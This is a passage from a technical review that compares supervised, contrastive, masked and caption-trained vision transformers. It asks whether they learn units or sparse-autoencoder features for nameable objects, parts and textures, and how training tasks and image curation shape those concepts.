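The labels assigned to DINOv2's units had higher scores on average, so those units had to meet a higher cut-off. Dorszewski and colleagues report that DINOv2 would stand out for having more concepts if all networks had the same cut-off. The supervised network's lead over DINOv2 is therefore weak evidence that training with human labels produces more nameable units.

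The cut-off does not explain the MAE's low count in the same way. The MAE had about the same average cut-off as the supervised network and CLIP, and slightly more labelled units, but those units represented fewer distinct concepts. However, the MAE also learned from by far the fewest images. A larger and more varied collection might have given it more concepts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its task.

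The study also provides little evidence about parts. None of its nine categories is for parts, and CLIP-Dissect does not reliably distinguish a part from the whole object.

### Two self-supervised tasks on the same photographs

In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared two Base-size transformers trained without labels on the same standard ImageNet images. One used MoCo v3, a contrastive method that trains a network to match two altered views of an image and tell them apart from views of other images. The other used SimMIM, which trains a network to fill in hidden patches, as MAE does, but without a deep separate decoder.

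The researchers first measured how far attention reaches, by averaging the distance between each patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by the amount of attention. In the later layers, attention reached much further in the contrastive network. Its maps often followed the outline of an object, but they were almost the same whichever patch was attending. The masked network's maps covered smaller areas and depended more on the patch. Park and colleagues measured this dependence with normalised mutual information:

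$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

Here $q$ is the attending patch, $k$ is the patch it attends to, $I$ is the mutual information between them, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is zero if every patch attends to the same places in the same proportions. In the later layers, the score was much lower for the contrastive network. DINO followed the contrastive pattern on both measures, while MAE and BEiT followed the masked pattern.

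Park and colleagues also tested how much the two networks relied on shape and texture. They trained linear probes on both networks and tested them on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with altered textures, then did the same with a transformer trained with ImageNet's labels. The contrastive network relied more on shape than the supervised one did, and the masked network relied more on texture. High-frequency noise, which disrupts fine detail, reduced the masked network's accuracy much more than the contrastive network's.

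On this measure, the supervised transformer fell between two networks trained without labels. The task explanation predicts this result, and differences in the photographs cannot account for it. However, the way each method prepares its images may contribute. Contrastive methods compare altered views of a photograph, and alterations such as blurring and colour shifts make textures a less reliable clue. These alterations are part of the training task in a broad sense, but separate from the loss.

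Park and colleagues then combined the two losses:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{masked}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{contrastive}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the early layers behaved like those of a masked network and the later layers like those of a contrastive one. Some combinations gave better classification accuracy than either loss alone, both with a linear probe and after retraining the whole network. The mixture of behaviours is good evidence that the task shapes what a network learns. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, with theorems on how masked training leads to diverse attention patterns and contrastive training to global ones.

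None of these tests measured single units. A masked network's preference for texture suggests that it should have more texture units, and Dorszewski and colleagues found this in the MAE. But a linear probe could also pick up texture information that no single unit carries.

### Objects and parts in six transformers

*Teaching Matters* extends the comparison to six transformers: a supervised network, CLIP, two networks that the paper classes as contrastive (DINO and MoCo), and two masked ones (MAE and BEiT). One experiment used photographs in which people had outlined objects or their parts. For each outlined region, the researchers averaged the vectors of the patches inside it, then grouped similar averages into clusters. They scored each network by how consistently each of its clusters contained regions of the same kind.

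For whole objects, the supervised network and CLIP did best by far, followed by DINO and MoCo, with MAE and BEiT well behind. The differences were smaller for parts. The supervised network was still the best, but DINO and MoCo came close to it and surpassed CLIP. MAE and BEiT were again last.

Two further tests show a similar contrast. One classified ImageNet photographs by comparing their CLS vectors with those of labelled training images. The other matched marked points on an object in one picture to the same points on a similar object in another. The table gives the result for each network's best layer:

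| Network | Photographs classified correctly | Points matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.8% | 28.6% |
| CLIP | 75.8% | 30.7% |
| DINO | 76.1% | 28.3% |
| MoCo | 71.6% | 25.9% |
| MAE | 45.2% | 22.7% |
| BEiT | 26.8% | 24.1% |
| Random vectors | 0.1% | 1.3% |

In classification, DINO was about 8 percentage points behind the supervised network and 31 ahead of the MAE. The MAE was at a disadvantage because nothing in its training required the CLS token to summarise the image. The six networks scored much closer together at matching points, a test that used patch vectors instead. The training task may therefore matter more for recognising whole objects than for telling their parts apart.

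These results conflict with part of what Park and colleagues concluded. They argued that a contrastive network distinguishes the patches of an image poorly because its later layers make them more alike. This would suggest that masked networks have better part features, but DINO and MoCo had the better part clusters in *Teaching Matters*. However, the two studies measured different things, and patches within one image can have similar features that are still arranged by part, as the matching animal parts in DINO showed.

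*Teaching Matters* also contains evidence against a strict version of the task explanation, since it found that two networks with similar tasks can have quite different final layers. The researchers compared the networks' final patch vectors using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether the same images are similar in both networks. DINO, MoCo and MAE resembled one another closely, and BEiT was less like them, even though BEiT and MAE both learn by filling in hidden patches. This may be because BEiT does the reconstruction in its last layers, while MAE uses a separate decoder.

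All six networks also developed attention heads that attend a fixed distance to one side of each patch, or above or below it. The researchers suggest that transformers need such heads to check how features are arranged, which convolution does by design. If so, some of the structure in these networks depends little on the training task.

### Whether two patches belong to one object

The wheel and the window of a car look quite different, but recognising the car may require grouping them together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether transformers represent which patches belong to the same object. They trained a probe on photographs with human-drawn outlines while the transformer itself stayed frozen. Given the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches, the probe estimates the probability that both lie on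 one object:

$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma\!\left(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\,y + b\right)$$

The learned matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ turn each patch vector into a shorter one, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so answering "different" every time is right for 72.6% of them. The published paper gives these results for Large-size transformers at their best layer:

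| Network | Accuracy | Share of the baseline's errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 14% |

A rule that assigned two patches to the same object whenever the distance between them was below a threshold reached 77.2%, slightly more than the probe on the MAE. Li and colleagues conclude that the ability to tell whether two patches belong to the same object is largely absent in MAE and depends on the training objective. One self-supervised network scored highest and the other lowest, with the supervised network between them.

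Versions of the study differ on how well the MAE did. The abstract on the conference website and an earlier version of the paper both list it among the successes and describe the ability as much weaker in supervised networks. The earlier version has the same three lower scores as the published paper but assigns them differently, with 84.2% for CLIP, 82.9% for the MAE and 76.3% for the supervised network. The published paper and the January 2026 revision both rank the MAE last.

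The later version is almost certainly correct. Even the earlier paper has an appendix graph that, according to its caption, shows the MAE close to the baseline in every layer. The results in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) also support the correction. Singal trained similar probes on another set of photographs and measured how often a pair from the same object scored higher than a pair from different objects. Chance would give 50%. CLIP reached 85% and the MAE 54%, though he tested only one layer of each.

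The mix-up also exposes a weakness in explanations based on the training task. The earlier version explained the MAE's supposed success by arguing that a network must infer which object a missing patch belongs to before it can reconstruct the patch. It attributed the supervised network's supposed failure to ImageNet labels covering only the main object in each picture. The published version says instead that category labels still provide useful information about objects. All of these explanations sound reasonable, even though the first two explain results that turned out to be wrong. A task-based explanation is much more convincing if researchers commit to it before they see the result.

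Li and colleagues also tested more directly whether grouping patches by object helps DINOv2 with its training task. They took the component of each patch vector that the probe uses and shuffled it among the image's patches. The DINO loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675, so this component helps the network with its task. But shuffling other components might also raise the loss, and a test on a finished network cannot show why the component formed.

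The study has limited relevance to object detectors. The probe did worse when it could only compare each number in one vector with the same number in the other, which suggests that the information is spread across many dimensions. Singal also found that the probes link nearby patches more readily than distant ones. In DINOv3, the estimated probability that two patches of the same object belonged together fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. Probes on DINOv2 and DINOv3 were also worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two cars, than objects of different classes. They grouped a part of a mug, such as the handle, with the rest of it as readily as two patches elsewhere on the mug. The probes therefore show that a network represents some objects as wholes, but not that it has detectors for their parts or that it connects properties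 to objects, such as blue to a particular circle. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* treats this last question as still open.

### Activities and abstract themes in CLIP

Captions describe more than the main object in a picture, so a network trained on them should form detectors for other concepts too. The many activity units in CLIP fit this prediction. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found further examples by synthesising images that excite units in CLIP and comparing them with the ImageNet photographs that excite the same units most.

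One unit's synthetic image resembled skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated it most included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. Ghiasi and colleagues describe it as a unit for morbidity. Another unit responded to a record player, speakers and a performer, which look different but all relate to music. Others seemed to detect views from above, pictures with several panels, and many copies of the same thing. The researchers report seeing no such units in transformers trained only as classifiers, whose units tended to detect single objects or common backgrounds.

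Their explanation is that CLIP has to match images to phrases that contain prepositions and adjectives as well as nouns. This is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different photographs, and its captioned web images may include many more horror scenes and concerts than ImageNet does. Training two networks on the same images, one with captions and one without, would separate the two explanations. The names of these units also depend on the few images that activate them most, so the morbidity unit, like the Monarch unit in AlexNet, may miss many pictures that fit its name.

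### Surveys of how understandable units are

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people can understand each unit, rather than what it detects. They reused a task from Borowski and colleagues, in which people study example images and then predict which of two photographs excites the unit more. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks.

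The survey's nine networks included a ResNet-50 and a Base-size transformer trained on ImageNet, and CLIP versions of both, trained on 400 million captioned images. When people studied photographs, they chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Learning from captions may therefore change what units respond to without making them much easier or harder to understand. But the survey included no DINO or MAE networks, so it did not test whether learning without human descriptions makes a difference.

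The near-equal scores also come from the easiest version of the task, and people did much worse when the two photographs excited the unit to more similar degrees. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later introduced an automatic score that agrees well with these human judgements, so researchers can add a network to the comparison without collecting thousands of human responses.

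### Missing pictures of DINO and MAE units

Feature visualization could show more directly how the training task affects units, but the main collections for transformers leave out the most relevant networks. Ghiasi and colleagues applied their method to 38 transformer variants and to CLIP, but not to DINO or MAE. Zimmermann and colleagues made no synthetic images for their transformers. They wrote in 2023 that there was no generally accepted method for doing so, and they considered one step of Ghiasi and colleagues' method hard to justify.

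The choice of units also affects which detectors a study finds. Ghiasi and colleagues obtained clear images for the 3,072 units in the hidden layer of each MLP, but mostly noisy patterns for the queries, keys and values, which have 768 numbers each. They suggest that a network has to pack many features into these smaller vectors, so single numbers respond to mixtures of features. The same may be true of the 768 MLP outputs that Dorszewski and colleagues labelled, so their counts could miss concepts that would be clearer in the hidden layer.

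A more informative comparison would use hidden-layer units from a DINO network, an MAE and a classifier, all with the same architecture and trained on the same photographs. For each unit, researchers could publish varied synthetic images next to the photographs that activate it most. If the task explanation is right, the MAE should have more units for fur and other textures, and fewer for dog heads, than the other two networks.

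## Whether nameable concepts sit in single units or in combinations of units

Counting detectors assumes that a network gives each concept its own unit. A network could instead represent dogs by a pattern of activity across many units, each of which also contributes to other patterns. Later layers can use such a pattern as easily as a single unit, because their units add up weighted inputs from the whole previous layer. But network dissection and CLIP-Dissect examine one unit at a time, so they would miss the pattern. If a network spreads many concepts across units, a count of detectors understates what it has learned. If self-supervised networks do this more than classifiers, part of the apparent effect of human labels is only a difference in how networks arrange similar information.

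### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

Zhou and colleagues tested whether individual units differ from random mixtures of units. Earlier research had found no difference. If that were right, it would make little sense to attach a concept to a particular unit.

AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 256 units, so its response at each position is a vector $a$ of 256 numbers. The researchers multiplied this vector by a random rotation matrix $Q$:

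$$r = Qa, \qquad Q^\top Q = I$$

Each number in $r$ is a weighted mixture of all 256 original responses. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying $r$ by $Q^\top$ gives back $a$, and a later layer's weights can include this step. Any drop in the number of detectors must therefore come from the change of units and not from lost information.

In an AlexNet trained on an earlier version of Places, the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Partial rotations had smaller effects, which grew with the size of the rotation. The number of detectors also fell when the team repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on the 365-category version of Places and the other on ImageNet.

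They also checked that a network could learn from a rotated layer. They froze the 365-category AlexNet up to its fifth layer, reset the later layers and retrained them. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

The drop in detectors supports examining single units, since concepts in AlexNet line up with units far more often than with random mixtures. But the accuracy figures show that two layers can hold the same information and differ fivefold in their number of detectors, so a low count is not enough to conclude that a network lacks concepts. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalization reduced the number of detectors in their networks without harming accuracy for a similar reason. Rescaling the responses may make it easier for training to rotate a layer. They rotated only classifiers, so it is still unclear whether the self-supervised networks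 of 2017 had so few object detectors because they held their concepts in mixtures.

The experiment also compares units only with random mixtures, and a well-chosen mixture could score higher than either. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues searched for the best combination of AlexNet units for each object part, the combinations scored higher on average than the best single units.

### More concepts than units

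One unit in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic units like this one suggest that networks may use combinations of units because they need to represent more concepts than they have units. Superposition is the idea that a network fits them in by giving each concept its own combination of units and letting the combinations overlap.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the images show dogs, wheels and windows. The network could represent all three like this:

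| The image shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 | Unit 1 plus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A wheel | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A window | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 |
| A dog and a wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both units are polysemantic, since unit 1 responds to dogs and windows and unit 2 to wheels and windows. Dissection gives each unit one name, so it could find at most two of the three concepts. A later layer can still separate all three. An activation difference (unit 1 minus unit 2) near 1 indicates a dog, one near −1 indicates a wheel, and a sum above 1.2 indicates a window. The scheme fails when a dog and a wheel appear together, because the later layer then responds as it would to a window. It is therefore useful only if most concepts are absent from most images.

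With hundreds of units there is much more room. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, explain that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units, and that nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other very little. They call the resulting picture the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network's activity $a$, a vector of $d$ numbers, is a sum of concept directions:

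$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $z_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. The hypothesis also requires many more concepts than units ($c \gg d$), almost perpendicular directions, and only a few nonzero $z_i$ at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds the combinations

If the hypothesis is right, researchers can try to recover the directions by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activity of the first. A common version, the TopK SAE, works as follows on the vector $x$ that represents one patch in some layer of a vision transformer:

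$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ first computes a score for each of several thousand features. The TopK step keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from the few that remain, with each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ serving as the direction for one feature. The vector $b$ is a learned offset. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction, with a small extra term that puts unused features to work:

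$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

This loss does not use labels. The SAE must represent every patch with only a few entries from its dictionary, which favours entries for things that recur across images. Every patch has its own $z$, so each feature has a response map that researchers can inspect as they would a unit's.

### Features from three kinds of training

Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), used TopK SAEs to compare a supervised vision transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP, all of Base size. Using ImageNet's training photographs, they trained one SAE per layer on the residual stream, the vector that each token carries from block to block and to which attention and the MLP add their outputs.

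The team first tested whether people find SAE features easier to understand than raw neurons. For each layer, they drew 640 features and neurons at random and hid which was which. Raters looked at the images and patches that activated each one most, then answered "yes" (1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) to whether it was interpretable. The researchers rated them first, then recruited 16 students with no expertise in the field, who spent about two hours each, to guard against their own bias. Both groups gave features significantly higher scores than neurons in every layer. Scores were lower in the middle layers, where some features represented things that take effort to recognise, such as vanishing points or the gap between two objects.

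The raw neurons in this test were apparently the 768 numbers of the residual stream. Ghiasi and colleagues had found that transformer vectors of this size give noisy synthetic images, while the wider hidden layer of each MLP gives clear ones. The ratings are good evidence that SAE features are clearer than the residual-stream numbers they were trained on, but the features may not be clearer than hidden-layer units.

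The researchers then annotated 200 features from each layer of each network, about 6,600 in total, and cross-checked one another's descriptions. They sorted the features into eleven categories: line, shape, colour, texture, object, background, position, miscellaneous, polysemantic, uninterpretable, and a broad "semantic" category for ideas hard to put in one word. In the supervised network, colours and lines were common in early layers, while objects and other high-level concepts were more common in later ones. One feature in a middle layer responded to the foreheads of various animals. Kim and colleagues report that DINOv2 and CLIP showed similar patterns.

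DINOv2 was trained without labels, yet its features divided among the categories much as the classifier's did, which is a serious problem for the view that object detectors depend on human labels. However, the categories are very broad. "Object" includes the sky, dogs and dogs' noses, so two networks could have the same share of object features and hardly any objects in common. It also combines wholes with parts, so the result does not show whether training with labels produces more of one than the other. The study did not include an MAE, so it cannot confirm the finding from single units that an MAE has fewer distinct concepts than DINOv2.

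A further experiment compares features with neurons in a different way. The researchers kept only the most important components of a network and measured how much of its score for the correct ImageNet category survived. They averaged the result over different numbers of components, with 1,500 photographs. Random selections preserved roughly 25 to 30% of the score. The best selections did much better:

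| Network | Best neurons | Best SAE features | Neurons as a share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 61.4% | 94.1% | 65% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% | 50% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% | 39% |

Single neurons came closest to SAE features in the supervised network. This would be expected if training on category labels concentrates information in single neurons, in which case counting units would be biased against DINOv2 and CLIP. But the pattern depends on a correction to how the team estimated which components matter. Without it, the best neurons preserved between 26% and 30% in all three networks. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that unit counts favour classifiers.

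The features also show how the supervised network combines parts to recognize an object. Its "freight car" feature draws on earlier features for containers, wheels and graffiti, much as InceptionV1's car detector draws on units for wheels and windows. Graffiti is a misleading clue because it often appears on freight cars but is not part of one. Kim and colleagues removed one feature for a misleading clue from each of seven categories. The network became better at telling photographs of the object from photographs showing only the misleading clue, and its overall accuracy fell by just 0.1 percentage points.

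### Features found in CLIP or DINOv2 alone

Similar proportions can hide differences in particular concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 24,576 features on CLIP and DINOv2 and inspected the results by hand. One CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest feature they found in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. Another CLIP feature responded to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. DINOv2 had features for visible details such as crumpled metal, but the researchers found none that responded to accidents across visual styles.

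These examples agree with the earlier finding that CLIP has units for abstract themes such as morbidity. Captions for pictures of Rio and of the Brazilian flag may both mention Brazil, even though the pictures have little visually in common. However, the researchers started from striking CLIP features and then looked for counterparts in DINOv2, so DINOv2 was more likely to appear deficient. The two networks also learned from different photographs.

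*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids the one-sided search by fitting a single dictionary to several networks at once. It then measures how evenly each feature's activity is spread across the networks. Features active almost entirely in DINOv2 concerned depth, perspective and viewing angle, with separate features for scenes seen from the left and from the right. Some features specific to SigLIP, a caption-trained network similar to CLIP, responded both to a thing and to text that refers to it. The paper suggests that DINOv2's features come from matching different crops and views of an image. Each network therefore has concepts the other lacks, and these differences broadly fit their training tasks.

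A feature could match a concept without affecting what a network does. To test for an effect, Stevens and colleagues trained a linear layer to label image patches from DINOv2's output, then suppressed a feature that seemed to represent sand. The predictions for sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while the predictions for other patches stayed much the same. This supports interpreting the feature as sand, though the evidence consists of selected examples.

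### A dictionary of 32,000 features in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues built a larger dictionary of 32,000 features. It represented the 768 numbers in each DINOv2 token with at most eight features at a time, and accounted for more than 88% of the variance in those numbers over 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. They then trained linear layers on DINOv2's output for three tasks and calculated how much each feature contributed to each task.

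For classification, many of the most important features represented objects and parts of objects. But for several categories, including rabbits, foxes and cats, the top three also included a feature the researchers call "Elsewhere". It is active across the image except on the animal, and it disappears if the animal is removed. It therefore carries information about whether a rabbit is present, even though it responds only outside the rabbit. Dissection would find about zero overlap between this feature and the rabbit, and someone looking at its response map might conclude that it detects grass.

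Outlining objects relied on other DINOv2 features, and the 50 most important all followed edges, such as those of limbs, ears and towers. Features for judging depth fell into three groups, which responded to converging lines, to shadows and to changes in fine texture. Hundreds more were active only in the model's "register" tokens, extra tokens that correspond to no image patch, and represented properties of the whole picture such as lighting and motion blur. A vocabulary of objects and parts would capture only some of these features.

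Fel and colleagues also measured how many of the 768 numbers each feature involves, using the Hoyer score of its direction $v$:

$$H(v) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert v \rVert_1 / \lVert v \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

In this formula, $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $v$, and $\lVert v \rVert_2$ is the length of $v$. The score is 1 if the feature involves only one number in the vector and 0 if it involves all of them equally. Random directions score about 0.2. The features scored only slightly higher, so most of them were spread over a large part of the vector.

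This is the most direct evidence that DINOv2's concepts are combinations of units, but the method may exaggerate how spread out they are. To make the dictionary more stable, Fel and colleagues required each direction to be a weighted average of vectors that real images produce. Those vectors are normally active in most of their 768 dimensions, so an average of them probably is too. The result also covers only DINOv2's output, not the hidden layers of its MLPs. *Rosetta Neurons* found single units in DINO networks that match units in other networks, so some concepts probably sit in single units and others in combinations.

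Other results conflict with the linear representation hypothesis. The directions were less perpendicular to each other than random ones, and some pairs, such as those for white shirts and black shirts, were opposites. Three features, which indicated a patch's position in the image, were active almost everywhere. Fel and colleagues propose that a patch's vector is a sum of positions among typical examples, for instance near "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a region rather than a direction, and a list of directions would describe only approximately what the network has learned.

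### Recovering labelled objects and fish parts

People named most of these features after looking at them, which leaves room for wishful interpretation. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether features match outlines that people had already drawn. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on DINOv3's responses to ImageNet photographs, then tested the features on ADE20K, one of the sources of Broden, which has outlines for 150 classes. For each class, they chose the single feature that best predicted it in some of the labelled photographs and tested that feature on others.

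Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were compared with two older methods, k-means and principal component analysis (PCA). K-means groups similar patches, and PCA finds the directions along which patches vary most. The Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct its input from its first few features alone as well as from all of them, so its early features tend to be more general.

| Method | Average precision over all classes | Classes with a precision of at least 0.3 | Top 16 patches that show the class |
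|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.03 | 2.6% | 80% |
| PCA | 0.09 | 7.9% | 61% |
| Standard SAE | 0.31 | 41.7% | 75% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.32 | 45.0% | 81% |

Average precision is the measure used in the earlier study of parts in AlexNet, but here its maximum is 1 instead of 100. Nearly half of the classes had a single feature that met a modest standard, even though the network never saw their labels. The last two columns also show, as Gale and colleagues found for units, that a feature's strongest responses can be quite pure even when it misses many examples. The k-means result shows this most clearly.

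Features matched parts better in a narrower test. Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE on DINOv3's responses to about 56,000 photographs of fish, then compared its features with outlines of ten body parts in another 4,600. Nine of the ten parts had a matching feature, and average precision was 0.61. The best matches they illustrate include features for heads, dorsal fins and eyes. Parts that covered fewer patches were harder to recover. This is some of the clearest evidence that a self-supervised network distinguishes parts, but the SAE was trained only on photographs of fish, and one trained on more general images might have few features for fins.

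The comparison shows that combinations found without labels can match human categories. Because it did not include DINOv3's own units or a supervised network, it does not show how much better combinations match those categories than single units do, or how labels would have changed the result.

### Predicting a network's groups from human attributes

Another approach avoids the choice between units and combinations by using the whole vector. A linear probe predicts a human label from a network's vector. In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) reversed the prediction. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their vectors, then trained a linear model to predict a photograph's cluster from human attributes. These included ImageNet's own categories and the outputs of classifiers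 for other objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

The score is the mutual information between the cluster $c$ and the attributes $y$:

$$I(c; y) = H(c) - H(c \mid y)$$

$H(c)$ is the uncertainty about a photograph's cluster, and $H(c \mid y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attributes are known. The score is high if the network groups images in ways that people can describe.

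Predicting a network's clusters from concepts, rather than concepts from its features, helps with concepts that combine attributes. Suppose a network has separate clusters for red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, with the red clusters at two opposite corners and the blue clusters at the other two. A linear probe for colour fails because no straight line separates red from blue. The reverse model succeeds because "red" and "square" together identify a cluster. In one self-supervised network, two clusters both contained French horns but differed in whether a person was present.

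Laina and colleagues normalised the scores so that they could compare networks:

| Architecture | Supervised | DINO | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.2 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| Vision transformer (Base) | 94.4 | 81.5 | 79.1 |

The supervised networks grouped images in the most describable way, which fits the case for labels. But the test gives them a large advantage. They had learned to assign these same photographs to ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the researchers sorted the photographs into 1,000 clusters, and the attributes included those categories. A perfect classifier would therefore score close to 100 almost automatically. Testing on Places photographs without ImageNet's categories would have been fairer, but the researchers did this only with self-supervised networks.

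Architecture made as much difference as labels. Replacing the ResNet with a transformer raised DINO's score by about 13 points, the same as the gap between DINO and the supervised transformer. A self-supervised transformer therefore came close to a supervised ResNet, so someone comparing models that differ in both architecture and training could easily mistake an effect of architecture for an effect of labels.

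### Objections to counting features

SAEs address one weakness of unit counts but add others. A layer has a fixed number of units, but researchers choose how many features an SAE's dictionary contains. The DINOv3 study used 16,384 and the largest DINOv2 dictionary had 32,000. A larger dictionary may split "dog" into several breeds. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary SAEs produce inconsistent features from one training run to the next, which is why they restricted theirs. A difference between dictionaries for DINOv2 and a classifier could therefore be partly due to chance. For a fair comparison, researchers would train several dictionaries for each network and report only differences larger than those between runs on the same network.

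Researchers also disagree about how to measure whether a feature is understandable, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three kinds of SAE on DINOv2, a supervised vision transformer and SigLIP. One of their measures, the autointerpretability score, relies on a language model. The model reads captions for the patches of five images that activate a feature strongly, guesses the concept, and uses its guess to predict the feature's responses to other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and real responses. Another measure, the monosemanticity score, is based on how similar the images that activate a feature are. These are the averages for a 100-category subset of ImageNet:

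| Kind of SAE | Autointerpretability: DINOv2 | Autointerpretability: supervised | Monosemanticity: DINOv2 | Monosemanticity: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.006 | 0.081 |
| TopK | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.049 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

Chiaburu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other datasets. Across all nine combinations of SAE and dataset, DINOv2 had the higher autointerpretability score in eight, while the supervised network had the higher monosemanticity score in all nine. They found no strong correlation between the two measures. The language model's scores correlated moderately with people's (0.62), but this check covered only 14 images and two features, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Until the field settles on a measure, researchers who claim that labels make features more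 or less interpretable need to specify which one they use.

The choice of photographs is a further problem. Kim and colleagues, Fel and colleagues and the studies of CLIP, DINOv2 and ADE20K all fitted their dictionaries to ImageNet, whose photographs were collected by category. An SAE has a limited number of entries, and they go to whatever recurs in its training images. The fish parts that covered few patches were hard to recover, and concepts that are rare in ImageNet probably are too. DINOv2 and CLIP each learned from at least a hundred million images, so an ImageNet dictionary may omit much of what sets them apart. This could help explain why the 6,600 features had such similar proportions in all three networks.

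Describing the features also involves human choices. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their annotation is subjective and may miss subtle concepts. They also showed annotators the ImageNet category names of the images that activated a feature, which could have encouraged annotators to see an object where they might otherwise have seen a shape or a texture. Showing annotators the patches without the names would help check for this.

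Some SAE features might appear even in an untrained network. Blue and green patches have different pixel values, and random weights preserve much of that difference, so an SAE fitted to an untrained network could well find features for colours and perhaps simple textures. Zhou and colleagues included an untrained AlexNet among the networks they dissected, and Le and colleagues measured how well the best unit detected faces before training. The SAE studies described here compare features with neurons, clusters or principal components, not with features from untrained networks. Fitting SAEs to untrained copies of the supervised network, DINOv2 and CLIP would show how many of the annotated features training produced. The colour features of the early layers are the most likely to appear without training, while a feature for animal foreheads is unlikely to come from random weights.

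## How far unlabelled training images already carry human categories

A self-supervised network receives no labels, but people choose its training images, and they often use categories to do so. This leads to an argument against treating such networks as evidence about images alone:

1. People chose the photographs, the way of cropping them and the training settings.
2. They had categories of objects in mind when they did so, or judged the results by how well the network recognised such categories.
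3. These choices affect which detectors form.
4. A dog detector in a network such as DINO is therefore not evidence that images alone can produce one.

People make such choices for every network. The argument depends on how closely the choices follow human categories and how much the detectors would change without them.

### How people selected the training images

DINO and MAE both learned from the standard version of ImageNet. Its creators started with category names and collected photographs for each, so every photograph was chosen because it shows something with a name. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, note that these photographs usually show a single object near the centre. The categories are also similar in size, with about 1,300 photographs each. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in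 Self-Supervised Learning*, point out that most real collections have a few very common categories and many rare ones.

DINOv2's 142 million images came mostly from the web, but Oquab and colleagues used existing datasets to decide which ones to keep. They gathered 1.2 billion images from web pages, removed near-duplicates and used a self-supervised network trained on ImageNet-22k (another name for ImageNet-21k) to turn each remaining image into a vector. For each photograph in the standard ImageNet training set, they took the 32 web images with the most similar vectors, and for each one in ImageNet-22k they took four. For smaller datasets, they sorted the web images into 100,000 clusters and drew up to a million images from clusters that matched more than three of the dataset's own images.

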